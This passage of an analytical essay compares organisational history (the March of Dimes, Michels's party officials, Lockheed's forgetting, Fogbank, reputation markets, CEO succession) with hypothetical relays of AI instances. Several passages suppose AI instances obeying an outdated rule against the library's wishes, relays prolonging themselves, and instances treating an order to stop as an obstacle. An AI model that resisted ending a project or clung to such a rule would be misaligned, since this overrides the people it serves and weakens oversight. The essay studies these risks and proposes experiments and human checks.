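Suppose the fourth instance in the library project is halfway through testing the overdue notices. It writes "Do not delete anything from the loans table" in the notes to keep its test data in place, then forgets to remove the line. The fifth instance obeys, so the finished program keeps a record of everything each borrower has read. This violates the library's main requirement, though no instance stood to gain from following the rule. If the fifth instance also has the library's original request, it may notice the conflict, but it cannot tell from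 the note whether there is a good reason for the rule.

Not knowing the reason for a rule differs from the devotion to rules that Merton described, and an experiment could distinguish the two. Some instances would receive only the rule, while others would also learn that it applied only until the tests were finished. If the second group deleted the records, the missing reason had been the problem. If they still refused, they would be attached to the rule itself.

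Training could produce such an attachment to rules in a model that has no career. Developers reward some responses during training and not others, and a developer who wants a model to follow instructions reliably might make it more rigid than the work requires. This would resemble Merton's extra margin of devotion, except that the rewards would have come before the instance started work. If the only problem is that an instance doesn't know the reason for a rule, a sentence of explanation beside the rule should be enough. Explanations helped much less in Vietnam, where many officers already knew why the routines did not fit but would have risked their promotion by abandoning them.

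## The March of Dimes: a charity that reached its goal and continued

In April 1955 an American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, reached its goal. Jonas Salk, a scientist it funded, had developed a vaccine that prevented polio. The foundation then took on other diseases, eventually settled on birth defects, and still exists as the March of Dimes. It kept its people and methods after most of its purpose had gone, whereas the American agencies in Vietnam kept routines that did not serve their purpose.

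Sociologists call this goal succession, which means adopting a new goal after reaching the old one or losing hope of reaching it. David Sills examined the foundation in *The Volunteers* (1957), just as the vaccine was ending the threat of polio. In a later encyclopedia article, *Voluntary Associations*, Sills credits the idea to Peter Blau, who had watched government agencies adopt new goals instead of clinging to old ones. Blau thought an organization has to do this to give its members incentives and justify its existence.

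### Who decided to continue

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had polio, created the foundation in 1938 and put Basil O'Connor, his former law partner, in charge. O'Connor led it for more than thirty years. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008), a history based on the foundation's archives, calls him an autocratic leader. He built a national headquarters and 3,100 local chapters, which raised tens of millions of dollars in small gifts for virus research, professional training and patient care. By 1954 the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to health charities, according to PBS, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats than polio.

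When Salk began work on the vaccine in 1951, O'Connor expected him to succeed. He compared himself to the head of General Motors, telling his friend Melvin Glasser that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete", and asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. The two men and Raymond Barrows, the executive director, considered whether the foundation had to close or could use its volunteers, fundraisers and researchers against another health problem. It could also have shrunk, finishing its work on polio and looking after existing patients before closing. O'Connor felt obliged to finish the work on polio, but he wanted to run a new program at the same time.

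Glasser turned to opinion research. In early 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public as well as chapter leaders and volunteers, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other fields if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. O'Connor concluded that closing would be "a criminal disservice to the American people", because the country would lose the foundation's experience, talent, popularity, community ties and scientific knowledge. The surveys were weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because Glasser had commissioned them to chart the foundation's future and many of the people interviewed already worked for it.

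The same assets influenced the choice of a new cause. Glasser drew up 28 criteria. One was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, so that it would suit a campaign for small gifts. He also compiled disease statistics and found 16 areas that urgently needed attention. In November 1956 he, O'Connor and Barrows met in the Bahamas with Thomas Rivers, the foundation's medical director, to choose the cause.

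The four men cared about medical need, but they also wanted a disease that suited their existing organization. They agreed that the problems of old age were a huge concern, but O'Connor thought these would not interest the chapters and offered no clear path for research. Mental illness was widespread, but the foundation would have had trouble finding useful work for its volunteers. Arthritis and birth defects fitted better. Both crippled children and required rehabilitation similar to that for polio, and Rivers believed that a virus might cause arthritis.

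In July 1958, O'Connor announced the new program, which covered arthritis, birth defects, disorders of the central nervous system and viral diseases, including polio. The renamed National Foundation was to be "flexible enough to meet new health problems as they arise". Its goal was now so broad that the foundation could never become obsolete by reaching it. Donors and volunteers had answered surveys, but they had no vote on the decision. In one rural county, according to the local newspaper report *Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*, O'Connor told the chapter's leaders about the new objectives by closed-circuit telecast, and the chairman welcomed the objectives.

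### Ten years of falling income

Many donors were less enthusiastic. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years. They did not return to that level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation. O'Connor blamed the public's habit of identifying the campaign with polio. The name therefore both helped and hurt fundraising. *A Means to an End*, an appeal from the period, reminded readers that the same organization had found the means of preventing polio, but the reminder also showed them that its famous task was over.

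By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for this care, but in 1960 he ended the payments. More volunteers than expected left as headquarters merged chapters to save money. The foundation was now supporting research on other diseases while withdrawing help from people who still had polio. This looks like self-preservation at the expense of the original purpose, although closing the foundation would have ended the payments too.

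The foundation recovered after it narrowed its work. In 1964 O'Connor handed the arthritis program to a new Arthritis Foundation, leaving birth defects as the main cause. Contributions rose in the next year's campaign for the first time in a decade. It had taken O'Connor several years after 1958 and a financial crisis to settle on preventing birth defects as the mission. The March of Dimes simplifies this in its own account of its history, giving it as the mission he announced in 1958.

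Sills had predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully because its volunteers had already made it more than an organization for fighting one disease. By 1967 he could report that it had. Baghdady and Maddock's figures suggest that he was right about the foundation's survival, but that the change was harder than the surveys had made it look. Many of the volunteers still thought of their chapter as part of "the Polio Foundation".

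### The Townsend clubs and Michels's party officials

The Townsend movement's succession was less successful. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed a monthly pension of $150, later $200, for every American who retired at 60 and promised to spend the money within 30 days. A national sales tax would pay for it. The plan was meant to both help the elderly poor and end the Depression. Its supporters organized local clubs, which claimed five million members at their peak, according to *Townsend Clubs*.

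The Depression ended, private pension plans appeared and Social Security gradually expanded. In 1955 the sociologist Sheldon Messinger published a study of what happened to the Townsend organization afterwards. He started from the observation that a movement's organizations can stay intact long after the movement has lost momentum. According to Sills's summary, the organization began to provide recreation for the elderly and to support itself through retail sales. It could no longer recruit effectively, and its membership fell sharply. Townsend himself kept advocating his plan, according to the Social Security Administration's *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography*, so the sales may have begun as a way to pay for the campaign.

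Other organizations have adapted with better results. Sills points to the YMCA, which put less emphasis on evangelism and more on athletics and social activities. It also opened its membership to women, boys and non-Protestants, and it grew. The American Red Cross added public health work and a blood donor program after the world wars. Sills warns that these case studies are too fragmentary to show when adaptation succeeds.

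An older theory explains why leaders might want an organization to outlast its purpose. Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, describes how unpaid helpers become professional leaders whom the members can hardly remove. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. Its early local representatives kept their ordinary jobs and received little or no pay from the party. Later the party needed full-time officials and opened a school to train them. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found jobs in it on finishing, and 40 had to return to manual work. Michels observed that those who went back tended to be discontented with the party.

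A party official who used to be a factory worker depends on the party for his income and social position. Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* how, in Michels's view, the party then becomes an end in itself rather than a means to socialism. Michels's officials became devoted to the organization, not to its rules like the officials Merton described. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, although their ideology required them to. He argued that they depended on their national states for their existence. He thought most leaders had good intentions, but that the needs of a large organization gradually changed what they did.

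Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected to the theory in a 1910 letter. Leaders can be more radical than their followers, and the two groups' interests do not always conflict. Many German workers wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, so officials who concentrated on wages may have been doing what the members wanted. Michels also used "oligarchy" for too many things. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* lists ten, from the emergence of leaders to the displacement of goals, and critics have argued that some can occur without the others.

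The theory fits only part of the foundation's story. O'Connor, Glasser and Barrows had positions to lose, but we can't tell from their statements how much this mattered to them. The volunteers had no income at stake. Some left when the polio work ended, but hundreds of chapters pooled scarce funds to help hospitals set up centers for the new diseases. Headquarters had taken away the chapters' old task of helping polio patients, and the centers gave them something tangible to do for their communities again. Blau's point about incentives explains the chapters' support for the centers better than Michels's point about salaries.

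### Bodies that closed when their work was done

Sills mentions the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence as organizations that did stop. Americans formed them to oppose British rule and dissolved them once the Revolution and the Continental Congress had achieved the groups' purposes. He lists them among the organizations still awaiting historical analysis. The foundation, by contrast, left archives, a staff to look after them and a reason to publicize its past.

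This makes it hard to tell how common goal succession is. If a hundred charities reach their goals and ninety close, a researcher who visits the remaining ten fifty years later will see only charities that adapted, and may conclude that charities always find new causes. Sills adds that organizations rarely attain their goals in any clear-cut sense, so there were few cases to study.

Sills's study is less open to this objection than most, because he did his research before anyone knew whether the foundation would survive. However, the foundation was already the strongest health charity in the country, and a small charity with no staff might have closed quietly. Selection could explain why we have heard of O'Connor and not of directors who closed their charities, but it cannot explain the decisions in the archives, such as his decision to hire Glasser four years before the public needed a new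 reason to give.

### Self-preservation in a relay without salaries

O'Connor's foundation recruited people to raise money, care for patients and study viruses, and nobody joined a Townsend club to help with retail sales. Glasser is a partial exception, because O'Connor asked him to worry about the foundation's future, but O'Connor's own job was to defeat polio. Yet both organizations did things that kept them in existence after their purpose had faded. An organization can therefore act to preserve itself even if it hired no one to do that. If the same is true of AI relays, a developer who has established that no instance tries to prolong its own run might still not know whether the relay will prolong itself.

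Michels emphasized that members depend on their organization for their livelihoods, but the instances in a relay have no livelihoods. An instance might imitate the human employees in its training data who find reasons to extend a project, but it would do so out of habit, not because it had a stake in continuing. The people around the relay do have livelihoods. A company that charges for the use of a model earns more from a longer project, and an employee who supervises the relay may be slow to declare the work finished. Comparing supervisors paid a fixed fee per project with supervisors paid by the hour would show how much of a relay's persistence comes from its supervisors.

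A second possible source is that survival helps with almost any goal, but this reason no longer applies once the goal is reached. After the vaccine worked, O'Connor had to appeal to a wider aim, better health, to argue that the country still needed the foundation.

An instance running out of room before finishing the library's loan program has a reason to make sure a successor starts, even if it doesn't value its own run. The library wants this. An instruction like "keep improving the library's services" is riskier because it has no end point. Every instance would have a reason to keep the chain going and might treat an order to stop as an obstacle.

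An experimenter could give one group of relays this open-ended instruction and tell another group to deliver the program and stop. After the program passed its tests, the operator would announce the end of the project. If only the first group resisted, the instruction would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would probably be some wider aim or habit the model learned in training.

Selection can work without a livelihood or a goal of surviving if relays differ in ways that affect how long they run, and if people or software copy the ones that last. The library's harness might start a new session whenever the notes list unfinished work. In one run, the fifth instance writes "All tests pass, project complete", and the relay ends. In another, an instance with the same weights adds "Possible next step: recommend books based on past loans". The harness then starts a sixth instance, which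 starts building a feature that needs the reading histories the library wanted to delete. If the staff later use the notes from this still-active project as a template for others, the habit of proposing more work will spread, even though no instance was trying to keep anything going.

Selection could act faster on relays than on charities, because an operator can run hundreds of relays in a week and delete the ones that finish. The operator can also block this selection fairly easily, by having the harness stop when the original request is complete and require a person to approve any new goal. The foundation's donors had a cruder check on O'Connor. They could stop giving, and their withdrawal helped push him towards a narrower mission. A relay with an automatically renewed budget would not face that check.

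## Shipyards, aircraft and Fogbank: how producers forget

The March of Dimes kept its skills after most of its purpose had gone. In factories the opposite can happen, and workers who know exactly what to make can no longer make it as well as before, or at all. Economists have tried to measure this loss in shipyards and aircraft plants. In one American weapons program, engineers who followed the surviving production records could not at first reproduce a material their predecessors had made in the 1980s.

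### Remembering by doing

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave an influential account of how firms remember in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, comparing a firm's routines to a person's skills. A practiced typist may be unable to say where a letter is on the keyboard without moving her fingers. Similarly, each worker in a firm knows his own job and the signal to begin it, such as a half-finished part arriving at his bench, but nobody knows the whole routine in detail. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, an economic study of aircraft production, quotes Nelson and Winter's claim that organizations "remember a routine largely by exercising it".

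On this view, a firm can forget a routine in two ways. Workers can leave and take their parts of it with them, or the firm can stop performing it for a while, so that even those who stay get out of practice.

Written instructions only partly protect against forgetting, because much of the knowledge is tacit. Some of it is unwritten only because nobody had time, and an interviewer could still collect it from a worker before she retires. She cannot put other parts into words, such as how a good weld looks as it forms, but an apprentice can learn them by working beside her. She may also have habits that affect the product without her knowing it. Nobody can ask her about those, but the apprentice may copy them by accident.

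Aircraft makers act as if something like this were true. They seldom change a production process once it is running, and executives told Benkard that even improvements can set productivity back by upsetting workers' routines. Lockheed twice moved production of its P-3 patrol plane to a new site. The first move, in the middle of a production run, was disastrous for the program. The second, between two runs, did little harm.

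### A formula for forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that the labor needed to build an airplane falls as the manufacturer builds more of them. His figures led engineers to adopt a rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% each time total output doubles. The rule gives a plane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month, so it leaves no room for forgetting. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, replaced total output with a stock of knowledge that shrinks every month:

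K(t) = λK(t−1) + output(t−1)

K(t) is the producer's knowledge in month t, counted in ships or planes. Lambda (λ) is the share of knowledge that the producer keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the producer forgets nothing and K(t) equals Wright's total output. If λ is 0.75, a ship counts as three quarters of a ship after one month and about 3% of a ship after a year (0.75¹²).

A producer working at a steady pace also eventually stops improving. Its knowledge, K, grows until the amount lost each month equals that month's output, which happens at monthly output divided by (1 − λ).

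| Kept each month (λ) | Left after a year without production | Most knowledge a steady producer can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | 4 months' output |
| 95% | 54% | 20 months' output |
| 96% | 61% | 25 months' output |
| 100% | 100% | No limit |

Small differences in the monthly retention rate therefore become large over a year. A shipyard that retains 75% of its experience each month has almost none of it left a year later, while one that retains 95% still has more than half.

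### The dispute over the Liberty ships

Argote and colleagues applied the formula to Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained in production depreciates rapidly, with estimates around the 75% in the table's first row. Yards that opened later were more productive from the start, so they had apparently learned from the older ones. But once a yard was building ships, it did not seem to benefit from what other yards were learning.

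The researchers also found that labor turnover did not explain why the yards forgot. This is surprising given the American experience in Vietnam, where advisers took their local knowledge home with them. One possible reason is that the yards had divided the work into simple tasks that newcomers could learn quickly. Another, suggested by Nelson and Winter's account, is that much of the knowledge lay in how the crews worked together, so a yard could lose it through any disruption.

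But the shipyards may have forgotten little. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". The data let Thompson account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labor for a time, and in a formula that only counts ships, the extra labor looks like lost knowledge.

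How much the yards had learned is also uncertain. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of learning changed when they accounted for the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the productivity gain also came at the expense of quality. The Liberty ships are therefore weak evidence for rapid forgetting, though they made the idea well known.

### The Lockheed L-1011

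Forgetting is hard to detect in wartime production, because a factory that never slows down has little chance to forget. Benkard points out that data from a steady military program might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting as well as a 25% learning rate with some. The L-1011 TriStar, a passenger jet, is a better test because its output varied between 4 and 42 a year as the airlines' fortunes changed. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984.

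At first, the labor needed per plane fell along the usual learning curve. The 112th plane, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then the hours began to rise. They reached a second peak with the 181st plane, completed in March 1980, although Lockheed had far more total experience by then than when it built the 112th.

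Benkard considers several explanations other than forgetting. There was a strike in late 1977, but production was already slow, and the second peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output had recovered. In 1978 Lockheed also introduced a shorter version, the L-1011-500, which did contribute to the rise in labor requirements. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other, so the first plane of the new type took about 25% more labor than one of the old type would have. But labor requirements had started to rise before the new version was introduced, and they kept rising for about two years afterwards.

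The formula fits nearly the whole history of the plane when it includes forgetting and the new version. The estimate of λ is 0.96, so Lockheed kept about 61% of its experience over a year. Leaving out the new version lowers the estimate to 0.952, which means Lockheed kept about 55%. Benkard also estimates that doubling the stock of experience cuts labor by roughly 35%. The main estimates imply that after a year without production, the next plane would have taken about 36% more labor.

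They also imply that each plane takes less labor when production is faster, because less experience fades between one plane and the next. Benkard calculates that if Lockheed had made a single version at 40 a year instead of 20, the average plane would have needed 13% less labor. Under Wright's rule, the faster pace would not have changed the labor needed per plane.

The reason Lockheed forgot is less clear. Benkard mainly suggests that it laid off workers when orders fell, could not rehire the same people when orders recovered, and had to train new ones. The company's contract with the machinists' union made this worse by giving senior workers the right to move into better jobs that came open and to displace junior colleagues in a layoff. A single opening could move people through as many as ten positions. Lockheed could therefore lose experience in a job even while the person who had it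 still worked elsewhere in the plant.

However, the data contain only labor hours and output, not who worked on each plane, so they cannot separate the effects of workers leaving, being reassigned, or getting out of practice. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?*, two economists who had analyzed costs at rival McDonnell Douglas ask whether workers really forget when an assembly line slows down, or whether other disruptions raise the costs. The L-1011 is good evidence that a producer's recent output matters more than its distant past, but much weaker evidence about where in the company the knowledge was.

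### A warhead material that came out too pure

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American warhead carried on submarines. The plant that made it in the 1980s closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. They had kept few records of the process, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

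The agency recognized the danger and made three plans. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and consider a substitute material that was easier to make. It carried out none of them properly. The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It dropped the substitute partly because the Navy wanted a material with a record in nuclear tests, and partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet in its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

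In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The agency launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, but it failed to solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute after all and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

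Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components for the refurbishment, published an account in 2009. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern safety standards. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead design depended on an impurity in the original material, so the engineers had to change the process to restore the impurity to its original level.

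The original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so they did not specify it, and their successors did not know to add it. The makers had not needed to know, because their process supplied the impurity every time. An experienced worker from the 1980s might have helped by insisting on the old method, even without being able to explain it.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the recipe. It blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting complex production from scratch, though it conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made this harder. Both accounts may be largely right. The engineers could have had a recipe and still been unable to make the material, because the recipe was incomplete in a way nobody could detect by reading it.

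Forgetting was not the only reason for the delay. GAO mainly blames poor management of a risk the agency had identified in advance, and notes that the plant's late opening matches the one-year delay almost exactly. With two years of trial production, the engineers might have found the problem in time, so the case is better evidence of how a record can fail than of how much harm such a failure does.

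Good records can still be very useful. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), workers at the Rocky Flats Plant, which closed long ago, documented in detail how they made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and these records now help the laboratory with its own production. The laboratory has also built an AI tool called Terrier that searches more than two million documents, most of them written by people who have since left. Such a tool can recover forgotten instructions only if someone wrote them down.

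Writers can't explain what they don't understand, but their records may contain evidence that lets someone else work it out. If the original makers had kept a chemical analysis of every batch, or stored samples, someone could later have noticed the impurity and asked whether it mattered. Raw measurements and old specimens are worth keeping because, unlike instructions, their value doesn't depend on the writer knowing what is important.

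### General skill and experience of the job

Benkard distinguishes the general skill of using a welding device, which a worker can take to any job, from knowledge of the details of welding one particular assembly. An aircraft plant loses both when it lays off a welder. A relay of AI instances loses only the task-specific knowledge, because the general skill is in the weights.

A relay's workers also cannot get out of practice, whereas Lockheed's experience decayed with time. If the library stops work on its loan program for a year, its files will be unchanged, and it can resume with a programmer exactly as good as before, provided the developer still offers the same model.

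A relay loses all unrecorded experience of the job at each handoff, because the whole workforce is replaced at once. Lockheed rarely lost everyone who knew a task on the same day, so those who remained could show newcomers what to do. If the formula counted handoffs instead of months, λ would be zero for unrecorded experience, and for recorded experience it would depend on how well each instance wrote and the next one read, which experimenters can measure.

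Nelson and Winter argue that organizations remember by doing, but a relay of AI instances cannot. A crew that installs the same door a hundred times gets better at it even if nobody takes notes. If a hundred instances each installed the same update to the library's program, the last would be no faster than the first unless an earlier one had written down a shortcut.

The kind of knowledge lost with Fogbank is a more complicated case, because instances that share weights also share habits they have never described. Suppose the library prints slips showing when each book is due, and its old printer cuts off the last character of every line. The model happens to end each line with a space, so the printer removes only the space. No instance knows about the fault and the notes do not mention it, but the slips are correct because each new instance writes the lines the same way. An apprentice might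 pick up such a habit by copying a veteran, but the instances get it from their common training.

Then the library switches to a newer model, which removes the apparently useless spaces, and the slips lose the last digit of every due date. Like the purer Fogbank, the cleaner code fails because nobody knew what the flaw was for. An old slip kept for comparison would reveal the change, but detailed notes from the earlier instances would not have prevented it.

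If the developer still offers the old model, the library can also start a new instance of it, give it the same files, and compare the program it writes with the new model's version line by line. The weapons agency could not do the equivalent, which would have been to bring back its 1980s workforce with the same habits and watch them make another batch.

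## Partnerships, firm names and chosen heirs: why members serve a future they will not see

Better records from the 1980s would have helped the engineers who later had to make Fogbank again, but would have done little for the people writing them. Any organization whose members leave has this problem, because preparing for the future takes effort now and much of the benefit goes to someone else. Economists have asked when a purely selfish member would make the effort anyway. One answer is that members may stay long enough to benefit from the next generation's work, and another is that they may be able to sell what they leave behind.

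### Young partners and old partners

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with short careers cooperate more when their organization has no fixed end and its generations overlap. Suppose a partnership always has two members, one young and one old. Each member is young for one period and old for the next, then leaves. Hard work takes effort worth 3 to a member and adds 4 to the firm's output, which the two split equally. The worker gets back only 2, so if nothing else mattered, nobody would work hard.

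Now suppose the young follow a rule: they work only if the old member worked when young. The old never work, since they will not be around for any later reward. If the next newcomer also follows the rule, a young member faces this choice:

| Choice when young | Payoff when young | Payoff when old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shirk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Working is better, even for someone who doesn't care about the firm. The young do all the work in this example because they are the only ones the firm can still reward. Cremer similarly found that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best.

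The incentive disappears if the generations do not overlap. If both members join and leave together, neither will work in the second period, because nothing follows it. Each knows that the other will shirk then, whatever happens earlier, so neither has a reason to work in the first period either.

A known closing date has a similar effect. The last young member will get no reward, so he shirks. The member before him then gets no reward and shirks too, and so on back to the first. An uncertain future does less damage. If a successor will join with probability p, the net benefit of working is −1 + 2p, which is positive when p is greater than one half.

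The rule also has a flaw, which Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, point out in a similar game. Suppose the old member shirked when young. Under the rule, the young member should shirk too, which gives him 0 now and 0 later, because the next newcomer will punish him in turn. If he works anyway, he gets −1 now and 2 later. He does better by working, so the threat of punishment is not credible.

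Under a stricter rule, members work only if everyone before them worked. This makes the threat credible, because after one lapse nobody can expect a reward again, but a single lapse also ends cooperation for good. A gentler rule would excuse members who shirked only to punish a shirker. Newcomers would then need to know whether someone had shirked and why.

Longer careers make cooperation easier to sustain. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that members can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement if their lives and the periods they share are long enough. But such proofs only show that cooperation is possible. If all members expect the others to shirk, each does best by shirking too, and the shirking can persist.

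In the laboratory, people often failed to cooperate. Offerman and colleagues recruited 77 people at Tilburg University for a game in which each player chose A or B at most once, after seeing all the earlier choices. A player's earnings depended on their own choice and the next player's. A typical player earned 50 guilders if everyone chose A and 30 if everyone chose B. But B always paid a player more if their choice did not affect the next player's. Players chose A, the cooperative option, in only 5 of 31 choices.

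In a second version, the players first read a recommendation to follow the strict rule, and 11 of 30 choices were cooperative. The researchers also had the players write down complete strategies, then simulated how these would interact. With the recommendation, cooperation started at 37% but fell to 7%, because a single player who always chose B could make everyone who followed the strict rule stop cooperating. Without the recommendation, cooperation stayed at about 18%.

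A later study, *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), tested the effect of overlap itself by comparing two-member organizations that replaced one member at a time with others that replaced both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping organizations responded to the organization's history, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially. Real partnerships may do better than these groups of strangers, but probably in good part because partners can choose their colleagues, talk to them and expel them.

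### A good name as a retirement fund

A partner near retirement shirks because nothing that happens after she leaves can affect her. Tadelis (2001) notes in *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* that concern for reputation can make people work hard during their careers, but that this incentive disappears as they reach retirement. An owner may have a remedy, because he can sell the firm when he retires and a buyer will pay more if it has a good name.

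Kreps (1990) used this idea in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* to explain how a firm can have a lasting reputation even if the people who run it do not stay. His textbook chapter *Transaction cost economics and the firm* has a numerical example. In each period, a new customer decides whether to trust a new seller. If the customer does not trust the seller, both get 0. If the customer trusts the seller and the seller is honest, both get 1. If the customer trusts the seller and the seller cheats, the seller gets 2 and the customer loses 1. A seller who does business once and then retires will cheat, so no customer trusts him.

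Now suppose the first seller sets up a firm called Honest A, Inc. Customers trust its owner as long as no owner has ever cheated. Each new owner buys the firm for 10 and can sell it for 10 in the next period if its name is still good. He values money in the next period at 95% of money now, so the sale is worth 9.5 to him.

| The new seller's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Do not buy the firm | 0 |
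| Buy it and cheat | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Buy it and be honest | 1 − 10 + 9.5 = 0.5 |

Honesty is profitable even though the owner will never meet the firm's later customers. The price can differ from 10, but it must be more than about 1.05, or the resale would be worth less than the extra 1 he could get by cheating. It also cannot exceed 20, or he would lose more by tying up his money than he earned from the customer.

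Within this range, the arrangement depends on expectations. If people come to believe the name will be worthless next year, nobody will pay for it this year, and the current owner has no reason to be honest. The name also cannot have a known last owner, for the same reason that the partnership cannot have a known closing date.

Customers also have to find out about cheating and agree on what counts as cheating. This is hard when something unforeseen happens. Itoh (2016) writes in *A Retrospective* that Kreps saw corporate culture as a set of principles that gives people a shared understanding of fair conduct in such cases.

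The need for visible good conduct can make a firm's work worse. Kreps's textbook gives the example of auditors, who check companies' accounts for investors. An auditing firm protects its reputation by following the industry's standard procedures even when another approach would produce a more informative audit, because outsiders can verify afterwards that it followed them. A valuable name can therefore make a whole firm as rigid about rules as Merton's officials.

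### Buyers who live off the name

In Kreps's example, a buyer who cheats loses 8 because the customers find out at once. If they find out slowly, cheating can be profitable. Suppose the buyer can deal with ten customers before any of them learns how he treated the others. At the same price, cheating them all earns him 20 − 10 = 10, while honesty earns him 10 − 10 + 9.5 = 9.5.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) considers a market in which some owners are better than others and customers cannot see when a firm changes hands. In such a market, people buy firm names even if the market will end on a known date. But there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. If there were, customers would trust every firm with a good name, so bad owners would want one too.

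*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a related model in which the price of a firm's name rises after a success and falls after a failure. An owner who plans to sell therefore gains from protecting the firm's reputation until he leaves. He has no financial reason to care what the buyer does with the name, so the sale may not protect the firm's purpose afterwards.

Other models cast doubt on whether such trade helps overall. Filipovich (2000) found that in economies with a finite number of generations and poorly informed customers, the trade did not improve outcomes and could worsen them. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retire, but that the trade can reduce what their reputation earns them while they work. All these results depend on assumptions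 about what customers can see, and none measures how often people who buy a good name go on to damage it.

### Chief executives and their heirs

The chief executive of a large company usually cannot sell it on retirement, but the directors can choose an heir early so that the old and new leaders overlap. In a relay succession, the heir serves as president or chief operating officer under the incumbent before taking over. Zhang and Rajagopalan (2004), in *When the known devil is better than an unknown god*, studied 204 changes of chief executive at undiversified American manufacturers between 1993 and 1998. Companies performed better after relays than after outside appointments or inside promotions without such an heir.

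Zhang and Rajagopalan (2010) suggest two reasons in a later article, *CEO succession planning*: the heir learns the job by doing parts of it, and the directors can watch him and change their minds before he becomes chief executive. An heir is also useful in an emergency. When the chief executive of McDonald's died of a heart attack in April 2004, the board replaced him within hours with Charlie Bell, his chosen second-in-command.

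However, companies that were already doing well were more likely to use a relay. A healthy company can plan a retirement years ahead, while one in crisis may have to fire its leader and find another quickly. If good performance tends to continue, some of the apparent benefit may not come from the heir. The study also found that relays helped most where earlier performance had been worse, which counts against this explanation. But a struggling company that still manages to prepare an heir may be better run than its recent results suggest.

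Some failed relays may also be missing from the comparison. Zhang and Rajagopalan cite research showing that many heirs leave without getting the top job, especially under a powerful incumbent. If the company then hires an outsider, the change looks like an outside succession, and the relay group includes only the heirs who lasted.

Tao and Zhao (2019), in *Passing the Baton*, used a larger sample and identified heirs by estimating each executive's chance of promotion. They too found better performance after relays, as well as less volatility. They also found that the length of the relay largely explained the difference between inside and outside successions. This supports the idea that overlap matters, although here too companies chose whether to prepare an heir.

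The advantage of healthy companies may be fragile. *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026) models a board that has to spend money to learn how good an heir is. When the chief executive is doing well, the board expects to keep him, so it spends less on studying the heir. If he then leaves unexpectedly, the board is unprepared. This is compatible with the 2004 result, because a successful company may have an heir in place whom its directors have hardly examined. Comparing companies whose chief executives died suddenly would be fairer, since no board chose the timing, but it would not explain why some companies had an heir ready and others did not.

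Overlap also gives the incumbent a reason to resist. Zhang found that a chief executive whose company performs badly is more likely to lose the job if there is a separate president or chief operating officer. Carly Fiorina refused to appoint a chief operating officer at Hewlett-Packard although the board wanted one, and the disagreement contributed to her dismissal in 2005. The management scholar Donald Hambrick, in an article from the Academy of Management, describes leaders who cannot imagine leaving and who sabotage the most promising candidates to replace them. Zhang and Rajagopalan suggest that boards agree on a departure date with the incumbent and reward him for planning the succession.

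### Handing over without overlap, pay or a sale

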